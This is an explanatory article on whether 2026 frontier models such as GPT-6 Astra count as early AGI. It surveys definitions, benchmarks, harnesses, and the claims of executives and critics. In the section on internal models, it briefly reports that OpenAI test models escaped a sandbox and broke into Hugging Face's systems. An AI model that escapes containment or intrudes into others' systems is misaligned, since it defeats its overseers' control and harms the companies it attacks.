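# Are today's AI systems an early form of AGI, and does the public know what they can do?

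## What do "AGI" and "proto-AGI" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Most definitions share that core, but researchers have never agreed on a more exact one. Whether such AI already exists became a public dispute on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Specialists disagreed at once. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI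 evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the publication that AGI has no definition stable enough to judge the model against.

Some researchers, executives and commentators hold that the leading models are already a first or partial form of AGI, and some also hold that most people have not noticed. Either claim could be true without the other. People might badly underrate a system that is still far from AGI, or have a fair picture of one that is close. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, that people often underestimate today's AI tools and also often overhype them.

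### History of the term

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, in a paper about arms races. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each destabilize relations between great powers. Gubrud had in mind AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any "industrial or military operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed." The examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. Such a system did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. What mattered was that it could take a person's place. (Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military," which makes it sound more abstract than it was.)

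Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and a group of AI researchers invented the term again a few years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI," was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence." Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives, including "strong AI," which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used for much the same idea. "Strong AI" implied that all existing programs were weak, which seemed an odd description of the chess computer Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used the term in a different sense, to do with whether a programmed computer has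 a mind. The dates are slightly uncertain. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the term to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel remembers the book coming out in 2005.

Goertzel also conceded that the word "general" is imperfect, because no real intelligence is totally general, since every system will be better at some kinds of problems than others. This still matters because a critic can always find something that a given model does badly, but such a gap counts against AGI only if people do not have comparable gaps.

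At first, only a small, unfashionable community used the term. Goertzel told Musser in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that people took you for "a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. Then companies adopted the term. OpenAI made it its mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is closer to Gubrud's idea of replacing people at their jobs than to the title of Goertzel's book.

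The term "AGI" also had legal consequences in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which first invested in 2019. The Chinese outlet Huxiu recounts the contract's history in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on why people still decline to call GPT-6 AGI. By its account, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, but the contract did not define AGI. In 2023 the two companies added a second trigger, a profit level of around $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the triggers with fixed dates, so that Microsoft's license now runs to 2032 and the revenue sharing to 2030, whatever OpenAI declares. Brockman's announcement of the AGI era therefore had no effect on the contract. Asked at the Astra briefing whether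 OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept," a remark that Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes from another reporter.

### Breadth, performance and independence

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up three properties that can vary separately: how many kinds of task a system can do, how well it does them, and how much it can do without a person directing it.

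Musser uses two examples to illustrate the difference between breadth and quality. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could barely write a coherent passage, but people could ask them about almost any subject. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks breadth alone is enough for a system to count as AGI, and told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language." On that view, AGI has existed for several years, though it performed rather poorly at first. But Musser observes that many people have lately begun using "AGI" to mean intelligence far above the human level.

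*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another DeepMind paper, gives working definitions of the two properties. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Above the lowest level, those people are adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate speakers. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance. The scheme rates AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a narrow "virtuoso", an example repeated in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

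Under the second definition, nobody can say how broad a system is without first choosing a standard. Consider a model that drafts passable contracts, diagnoses and lesson plans. It is very broad compared with an untrained person, but it may be narrow compared with lawyers, doctors and teachers, because it reaches their level in only one of the three fields, or in none. Two people can look at the same outputs and disagree about generality because they have chosen different standards. Morris and colleagues argue similarly, in reply to Agüera y Arcas, that if a model can do mathematics or write code but is not reliably correct, its generality is not yet very meaningful.

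Autonomy, or independence in acting, is a separate property because it depends partly on the people who build the product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from ability. The paper describes five versions of a product that use the same model and receive the same request but give the user different roles. A company can therefore make a system more autonomous without making it more able, by removing the points at which it stops for approval. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI ("highly autonomous"), while Agüera y Arcas's test of breadth does not mention it.

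The same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another, depending on how each weighs these properties. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined three of the most cited recent proposals and concluded that each measures a different quantity. He predicts that better evidence about the models will not by itself end the argument over the word. That seems right. Even if there is no agreed answer to whether a model is AGI, researchers can measure what share of a list of tasks it completes at a professional's standard, or how long it works before it needs help.

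### "Proto-AGI"

"Proto-AGI" is an informal label, with no technical definition, for something that looks like an early version of AGI. Writers tend to use it when "AGI" seems too strong and "chatbot" too weak. The education writer Stefan Bauschard applied it to Astra the day after its release, in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026). He credited Astra with a major advance in using computers, learning quickly and sustaining long chains of reasoning. He found no public evidence of robust human-level intelligence across the full range of real life, of open-ended invention, or of superiority at most economically valuable work.

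Researchers have coined several similar terms for early forms of AGI, but they define them differently. Morris and colleagues use "Emerging AGI" for their first level, which covers general systems that equal or somewhat surpass an unskilled person, and in 2023 they placed ChatGPT there. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) uses "Embryonic AGI" for the best systems of its day, which matched or beat people on particular tests. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets a much higher standard for "Baby AGI," the fourth of its five levels and one step below full AGI. To qualify, a system must keep improving itself above a set rate in several domains, carry projects over at least 30 days, and extend itself to at least one new family of software tools. A model could easily qualify as Embryonic AGI but fall far short of Baby AGI.

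Here, "proto-AGI" means a system that has broad abilities but falls short of AGI in some of them. AlphaGo does not qualify, because it is not broad. The chatbots of 2023 are a harder case because they fell short in most abilities, not just some. Morris and colleagues rated them competent at short essays and simple programming but no better than "emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. The boundary is vague, and the label conveys little unless its user says which abilities are missing and how badly. Someone who calls Astra proto-AGI and someone who says it is not AGI may agree on every fact about it, and Bauschard holds both positions in the same article.

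### How the systems work and how researchers test them

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers have it repeatedly predict the next word in passages from an enormous body of text. After each guess, a mathematical procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right word a little more likely. As Musser explains, predicting well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, a model that can complete a sentence about the boiling point of water at high altitude has, in some form, learned a piece of physics. The finished model writes by the same method, producing one word (or fragment of a word) at a time. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

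Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. They give the model tasks, score its many attempts, and adjust the numbers so that behavior like that in the high-scoring attempts becomes more common. The scores may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as running computer code against tests or using software to confirm each step of a formal mathematical proof. Researchers call tasks with such automatic checks "verifiable." These tasks suit reinforcement learning well because a computer can score millions of attempts cheaply, which isn't possible for eulogies or negotiations.

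An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to complete a task in several steps. After each action, it gets the result back and chooses the next action, until it finishes the task or stops. Axios reported that in one of OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.

The model cannot click or save a file by itself. Other software, called the harness, gives it the task, keeps its notes and carries out the actions it chooses. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar little games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at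 a cost of about $26,000. With a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people use. They admit that this has an awkward result, similar to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Because a score reflects both the model and the harness, anyone comparing two models needs to know which harness each one used.

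ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. Burnell and colleagues advise keeping the tasks private, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the top scores are so high that it no longer separates the best models, which can happen quickly. The leading model had scored 0.50% in an earlier ARC-AGI-3 ranking described by R&D World, a trade publication. On the day of Astra's release, Brockman declared the benchmark saturated. ARC Prize called the result a step change but, as R&D World also noted, did not take it as proof of AGI. The games are bounded and follow fixed rules, whereas much of life is open-ended. Saturation shows that models have become too capable for a particular test, which may cover only a small part of what people can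 do.

All of this concerns models that outsiders can examine. Companies also use internal models, which they have not released to the public. Astra was one for a time, because OpenAI slowed its release to add safety tests after finding that its hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. The public learned of other OpenAI models in July 2026, while they were still in testing, because they had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Internal models complicate the claim that the public has not noticed what AI can do. Some people have not looked closely at the models available to them, but nobody outside the companies can try the internal ones. The public depends on the companies and their staff to disclose what those models can do.

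## Who says an early form of AGI already exists, and on what grounds?

Executives at Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia have said that AGI exists or is arriving, and so have several academics and programmers and at least one novelist. They rely on different arguments, and a reader can accept any one and reject the rest. Some point to the range of tasks that one model can attempt, some to test results that would prove general intelligence if a person had achieved them, and some to the long jobs that agents now finish. Brockman's argument is about how people will look back on 2026.

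### Breadth

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist, set out the argument from breadth in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Earlier AI programs, they observed, did only the jobs that engineers had fixed in advance. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections, and Deep Blue played only chess. A language model can attempt tasks its designers never imagined, because a user can describe a new task in words or show the model a few examples. The essay gives the example of an "equiantonym," a pair of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "rich" and "poor." A user can explain the term to a model instead of building a new program to find equiantonyms.

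Agüera y Arcas and Norvig listed five kinds of breadth in AI models: topics, tasks, languages, media such as text and images, and the ability to take on new tasks from instructions. They concluded that the most important parts of AGI already existed, though they acknowledged that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People now recognize ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it to do many different things.

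Agüera y Arcas has since tried to explain why training on text should produce such breadth. He told Musser that language is "AGI-complete," meaning that a system that masters it gains much wider abilities. Human brains work differently, since some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak but can still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. His 2025 book, as MIT's Poggio Lab describes it, goes further, arguing that intelligence is prediction, whatever physical system does the predicting. The novelist Robin Sloan reached a similar conclusion about AGI in January 2026, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Sloan argues that the key word is "general" and that language models are the first AI systems to deserve it.

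Earlier in 2023, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, made a more cautious claim. They wrote in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that the model could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits their paper with making explicit the claim that language models have a form of general intelligence. Standard test questions may appear in a model's training data, so the team wrote many of its own, in fields including mathematics, coding, medicine and law. In one, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn by writing code for a graphics program.

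The team admitted that this method was informal and somewhat subjective. A bigger problem was that OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so outsiders could not tell which tasks were new to the model. This matters because developers can make a model good at a set of tasks with enough training data, and its scores then need not reflect any general ability to reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarizes this older objection, which comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiments have little bearing on current models, but it is still difficult to prove that a task is new to a model.

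The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied to the Noema magazine essay within about a week. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, disputed its claim that models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and others can score. The models of the time could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. Marcus and Davis also objected that the essay lowered the standard for AGI, and reported that Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, agreed with them on that point.

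They also argued that engineers often find new uses for an invention without making it intelligent. For example, graphics chips were developed for video games and later used to mine cryptocurrency. The comparison seems weak, because someone had to write new software for each of those uses, whereas a user can give an existing language model a new task in a sentence. Their best point is that nobody yet knows what the other parts of AGI are or how hard they will be to build, so nobody can say that the most important parts already exist. The breadth of language models shows that they differ in kind from Deep Blue, but not that only details remain.

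### The evidence we accept from people

In February 2026 Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They argue mostly that AI should not be held to standards that people don't meet. They start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that they reject several demands critics often add to this definition. A general intelligence need not be perfect or master every field, since no person is perfect or has mastered everything, and it need not work like a human brain or surpass people.

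Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes ordinary conversation and passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. In a 2025 experiment, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the lower two. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their further argument that we do not look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

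Several critics replied that how a system produces its answers matters as well as the answers. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, used the old example of a giant look-up table that stores a reply to every possible message. It could hold a perfect conversation without being intelligent, so good behavior does not guarantee intelligence. But Chen and colleagues offer behavior only as evidence, and a language model is not a look-up table, so the example does not settle how strong that evidence is.

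In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that the comparison with people treats two unlike things as equally mysterious. Nobody fully knows how human minds work, Vannacci argues, whereas engineers built language models and know their basic mechanism, the statistical prediction of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they understand anything. But "it predicts text" doesn't explain why a model solves one hard problem and fails at another. Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the abilities arose. Even a complete account would not settle the question, because a complete account of the brain would not show that people lack intelligence.

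In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of another reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer experimental evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions, and their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. This difference matters to anyone relying on the ratings. Because it is a difference in behavior, which researchers found by testing more carefully, it counts more against the tests that Chen and colleagues chose than against their idea of judging by behavior.

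The strongest reply to the Nature comment is that we have good reason to accept weaker evidence from people than from AI systems. It combines two points. Maudlin argued that considering where an answer came from is reasonable, not biased, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had conceded in 2023 that when a person passes a law exam, we assume that he or she can also do many related things the exam did not cover. Long experience with people makes that assumption safe. But a developer may have tuned a model to the kinds of questions on the exam, in which case the same score is weaker evidence of what else the model can do.

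The definition also seems to change partway through. Daniel Story pointed out at Daily Nous that the comment defines AGI by the tasks humans can do, but then calls it biased toward humans to require control of a body. If moving around and handling objects involve cognitive tasks, the definition includes them. An anonymous reader of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a thread on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thought the standard was too lenient in another way. The comment doesn't require models to equal specialists in every field, since no person could, but no person has a model's memory or computing power either. The reader likened this to firing a shell from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

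### Agents that do the work

Chen and colleagues don't think AGI has to act on its own. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered when asked. In early 2026, however, some programmers who used the newest coding agents every day began to argue that these agents were AGI because they could act on their own. They reasoned that people in 2018 would have expected AGI to think through unfamiliar problems, make plans, pursue goals and attempt most tasks a human can. The new agents did the first three and could at least try a very wide range of computer work, so the programmers thought someone from 2018 would have called the agents AGI.

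Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also cited agents when he said "I think we've achieved AGI" on a podcast in March 2026, pointing to the popularity of ones such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). He then seemed to walk the claim back slightly (Field, 2026).

OpenAI President Greg Brockman thinks the important step is that a model can now operate a computer through its screen, as a person does. He told reporters that this could count as the start of the AGI era (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he explained that until recently, programmers had to write a separate connection for each piece of software they wanted an AI to use, and many programs offered no way to connect. A model that can use the screen, mouse and keyboard can in principle use any software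 a person can.

Brockman also described how OpenAI used one of its models to help design a computer chip called Jalapeño. About a month before a deadline, the engineers had to choose between studying the improvements the model had already made and letting it look for more, and they let it continue. When they read through the changes, they found that many had been on their own list but that they would never have had time to make them. This is the kind of work that would support the argument from function, though OpenAI is the only source for the story. The engineers could also rely on the changes before they understood them because they had written the design so that they could verify it was correct, and few offices can check their work that way.

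Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that models lack lasting goals of their own, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to define their tasks and correct their mistakes. They wrote before Astra, and some of this may be changing. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI staff had spent much of the year writing detailed instructions for its models, and that some of those instructions now make Astra's work worse. But Astra's users still choose the job and decide whether the result is acceptable. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, finds it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals when its situation changes, which is a much harder requirement than finishing an assigned task.

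The appeal to 2018 also relies on reconstructing, eight years later, what people would have said. OpenAI's charter, which does date from 2018, defines AGI by economically valuable work. Planning and using tools are part of such work, but a system can do both and still make too many errors to replace the people who do the work now. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials did not include a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable tasks. The omission doesn't prove that Astra did badly, but it means OpenAI announced the AGI era without the result closest to its own definition of AGI.

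### Looking back from the future

Brockman mostly avoided saying that Astra meets any definition of AGI. He told reporters that Astra might be the answer if people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created. "I think it's going to be about this time," he said, as quoted in Information Age. According to Forlini, he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thinks it came in bits and pieces. In his Stratechery interview before the launch, he said the model that crosses most people's threshold could be Astra, the one before it or the one after it.

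This is partly sensible, because people may only be able to say when a gradually improving technology became important after they have seen what followed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reasoned the same way in 2023 when they predicted that "decades from now" people would recognize that year's models as the first true AGI. The two predictions put the beginning about three years apart, and no one can yet tell which, if either, future historians will accept.

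Their ENIAC comparison also relies on future AGI building on today's language models. People regard ENIAC as the first of its kind because later computers kept its essential feature, the ability to run many different programs. Today's models will look like the first examples of AGI if future AGI is a larger or better-trained language model, but if it requires a quite different invention, they may look more like a useful technology that came before it. Brockman's prediction therefore depends on where research goes next, and a person who doubts that language models lead to AGI has no reason to accept it. Siegler doubts there will ever be a single moment to look back on.

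### What the speakers stand to gain

Huang made his second declaration of the year on September 6, three days after Astra's release, when he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." He gave almost no argument. According to The Free Press Journal (2026), he cited the rapid progress of OpenAI's models, credited Nvidia hardware with training Astra, and said that another 400,000 Nvidia processors were on their way. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had deleted an earlier version of the post, which claimed that OpenAI used 300,000 chips to train the model, three times the number he gave later. Marcus responded within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions."

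Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, and Brockman's company, OpenAI, sells access to Astra, so both gain if customers and investors believe that AGI has arrived. Some people at OpenAI have been more guarded. Shortly before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age. His remark makes it harder to treat the AGI era as a technical finding by the company. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post.

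Under its old contract with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. Microsoft researchers still wrote the "Sparks" paper while the AGI clause was in force. They may have had other reasons to praise GPT-4, which Microsoft was putting into its products, but the contract gave their employer a reason to deny that it was an early form of AGI. By September 2026 the clause was gone, so Brockman risked less by using the term "AGI" loosely.

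A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, and it matters most when there is little other evidence. Anyone can examine the olympiad results that Chen and colleagues cite, or test a model on a task of their own, and the results do not depend on who profits from them. Huang's post offers no comparable evidence, so readers have only his judgment to rely on, and he has a large stake in the answer. A company's interests can also influence which results it publishes, which is one reason the missing GDPval score deserves attention.

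Critics also have a stake in the question. Marcus has spent years arguing that language models are not enough for AGI, and has proposed a public bet on the subject. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts a weak form of Huang's conclusion and criticizes Marcus for moving the goalposts, saying that several of the ten requirements in his bet describe something closer to superintelligence. Like Huang's post, this complaint should be tested, in this case by reading the ten requirements and asking how many people could meet them.

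## Do current models meet the proposed definitions of AGI?

Neither Brockman nor Huang said which definition of AGI he meant, which prompted the AGI Society to publish *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950 and concluded that none of the tests is generally accepted. Judging whether Astra is AGI therefore requires trying several definitions and seeing how much the answer changes. The five below are among the most discussed, and they set very different standards.

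### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." which is ambiguous in several ways. "Most" could refer to hours worked, wages paid or the number of different jobs. "Humans" could mean average people or the people who do the job now, which is a much higher standard in accounting or surgery. The charter also doesn't say whether physical work counts. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues infer that it does not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. They add that a system could be capable of a job but produce no economic value because the law prohibits its use, so they prefer to ask what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

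Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, had already claimed that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, countered in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that Opus 4.5 could not yet do some useful mental work that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

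One such failure cannot show that models fall short of a definition based on "most," but Cotra also gave a broader reason. Agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She thought this explained why they succeeded less often at long, open-ended projects even as they beat experts at one-off tasks, and she doubted that better prompts or software around the model would fix it. This weakness would affect a great many jobs, because employers usually expect people to keep learning after they start.

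Cotra did not think the word "AGI" was worth arguing over much. She proposed a milestone that would be harder to dispute, a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, power supply and robots they need, could keep making copies of itself if every human died. She thought this might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expected many people who say we already have AGI to find that forecast crazy. If they do, they mean something much weaker by "AGI" than she means by a fully capable AI.

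Astra is a better candidate than Opus 4.5. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results from several tests of office work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, more than double the 18.1% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use and gives partial credit, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. It also scored 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks and 50.0% on its internal design tasks.

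OpenAI published these figures without saying how a human professional would do on the same tasks. Astra is far behind if a skilled worker would finish nearly all of AutomationBench, but ahead if the worker would finish only a third. The charter defines AGI by comparison with people, so applying its definition requires human results as well. Astra is a large improvement on Sol, but it fails at many of the tasks OpenAI itself chose, so it probably doesn't yet outperform people at most paid work.

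In *Do we already have AGI?*, a post about the models of early 2026, Todd thought AI clearly did not meet OpenAI's definition. But he took the definition to mean that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. "Almost any" is stricter than the "most" in OpenAI's charter, so a future model could meet the charter's definition but fail Todd's version.

### DeepMind's levels and profiles

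Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid that sorts systems by breadth and performance. A general system must be able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks and learn new skills. The "Emerging" level is based on a comparison with unskilled people. At the next level, a "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. "Expert" begins at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

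The grid helps explain why people misunderstand each other when they discuss AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging and OpenAI's at Virtuoso, three levels higher. They think Competent AGI best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and in 2023 they judged that no public system had reached it. According to Todd, they still placed the best models at Emerging in their 2025 update.

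To be a Competent AGI, a system must match the median skilled adult on "most cognitive tasks." The paper isn't entirely consistent about how many tasks count as "most." It sets no percentage but says the figure is likely to be "very high," if not quite 100%. It also says that finding tasks people can typically do but the system cannot is enough to show that the system has not reached a level. A system that matched skilled adults on 60% of tasks would pass if "most" means more than half, but fail under either of the other rules.

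Astra is well above the Competent level on some tasks. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that very few people could attempt. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous limit of 240. For most kinds of work outside mathematics, however, OpenAI reported the share of tasks completed and gave no human percentiles.

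Todd listed several things that the models of early 2026 did worse than almost anyone, including managing a project for more than a couple of days, finding their way around a website, dealing with someone trying to cheat them, and knowing how confident to be. Astra's computer-use scores suggest that it is much better at using websites. OpenAI said much less about the other three weaknesses in its announcement. Astra is clearly above the "Emerging" level on many tasks, but whether it is a Competent AGI depends on how many of the remaining tasks it has to pass.

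DeepMind has since begun to build a more exact measure. Burnell and colleagues divide thinking into eight basic faculties: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and the executive functions that people use to plan and to resist impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Researchers would give a model and a large sample of people the same private tasks for each faculty, with the same instructions and tools. They would then plot the share of people the model beats on each of the ten faculties, rather than combine the results into one total.

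The sample would be ordinary adults with at least a high-school education. This test is easier to pass than the one in the *Levels* paper, which compares a model's legal work with that of lawyers. A model could beat the median adult in all ten faculties and still do worse than professionals in every occupation.

The only profiles published so far describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found good tests for problem solving, perception and knowledge, but large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026 they announced a public contest to build the missing tests. Three of the weaknesses Todd lists (long projects, hostile people and misplaced confidence) depend heavily on the faculties that are hardest to test.

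### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives models a score out of 100. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper's 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests, and gave each 10 points. Psychologists developed the theory over a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. For example, if people who are good at one memory test also tend to be good at others, the tests probably draw on a common ability.

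GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, earned all 10 points for mathematics and all 10 for reading and writing. It earned 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and 6 for hearing. It got 4 points each for working memory, vision and retrieving what it knows, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Its total score was 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4 two years earlier.

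The tests of memory storage are easy for people. A user might ask the system to recall an address from earlier in the day, summarize the ending of a novel draft it read yesterday, or format a balance sheet to match a standard discussed that week. GPT-5 scored zero on all three kinds of memory in this category. A model that scores zero here can score at most 90% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even 90% would be misleading, because the model would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

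The 57% figure is out of date, but Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website in August 2026. Astra would surely score higher, because GPT-5 lost 3 points for reasoning, partly on abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, and Astra scored 95.0% on the second version of that benchmark.

Memory is harder to judge. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes when a conversation gets too long for it to hold, and it can search the earlier parts for details the notes leave out. With such notes, a model might pass several of the memory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not be satisfied, because they call such methods "capability contortions," in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They want a system that keeps learning from experience, possibly by adjusting the numbers inside the model.

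This objection fits poorly with the method Hendrycks and colleagues use. Their tests check whether the system can recall the address, and a person who looks it up in a notebook has also remembered to write it down. But they also have a practical reason to doubt that notes are enough. They argue that loading past material into a model's working memory is expensive and fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. The best way to settle the question for Astra would be to give it such a job, with its notes, and see whether it improves as a new employee would.

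Aguilera Briones sees a strength and a weakness in the scheme. Psychologists drew up the theory for other purposes, so the people proposing the definition can't change the list of abilities to suit a new model. But they did choose how to adapt the tests to machines, how much each ability counts and how to combine the scores, and these choices affect the result. If memory storage counted for 20% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%.

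The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the test, from calculus to judging musical pitch, and many college graduates would fall short. A model that scores 85% might therefore outscore many people who are considered generally intelligent, but we can't tell how many without people's scores on the same tasks.

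### Efficiency in learning

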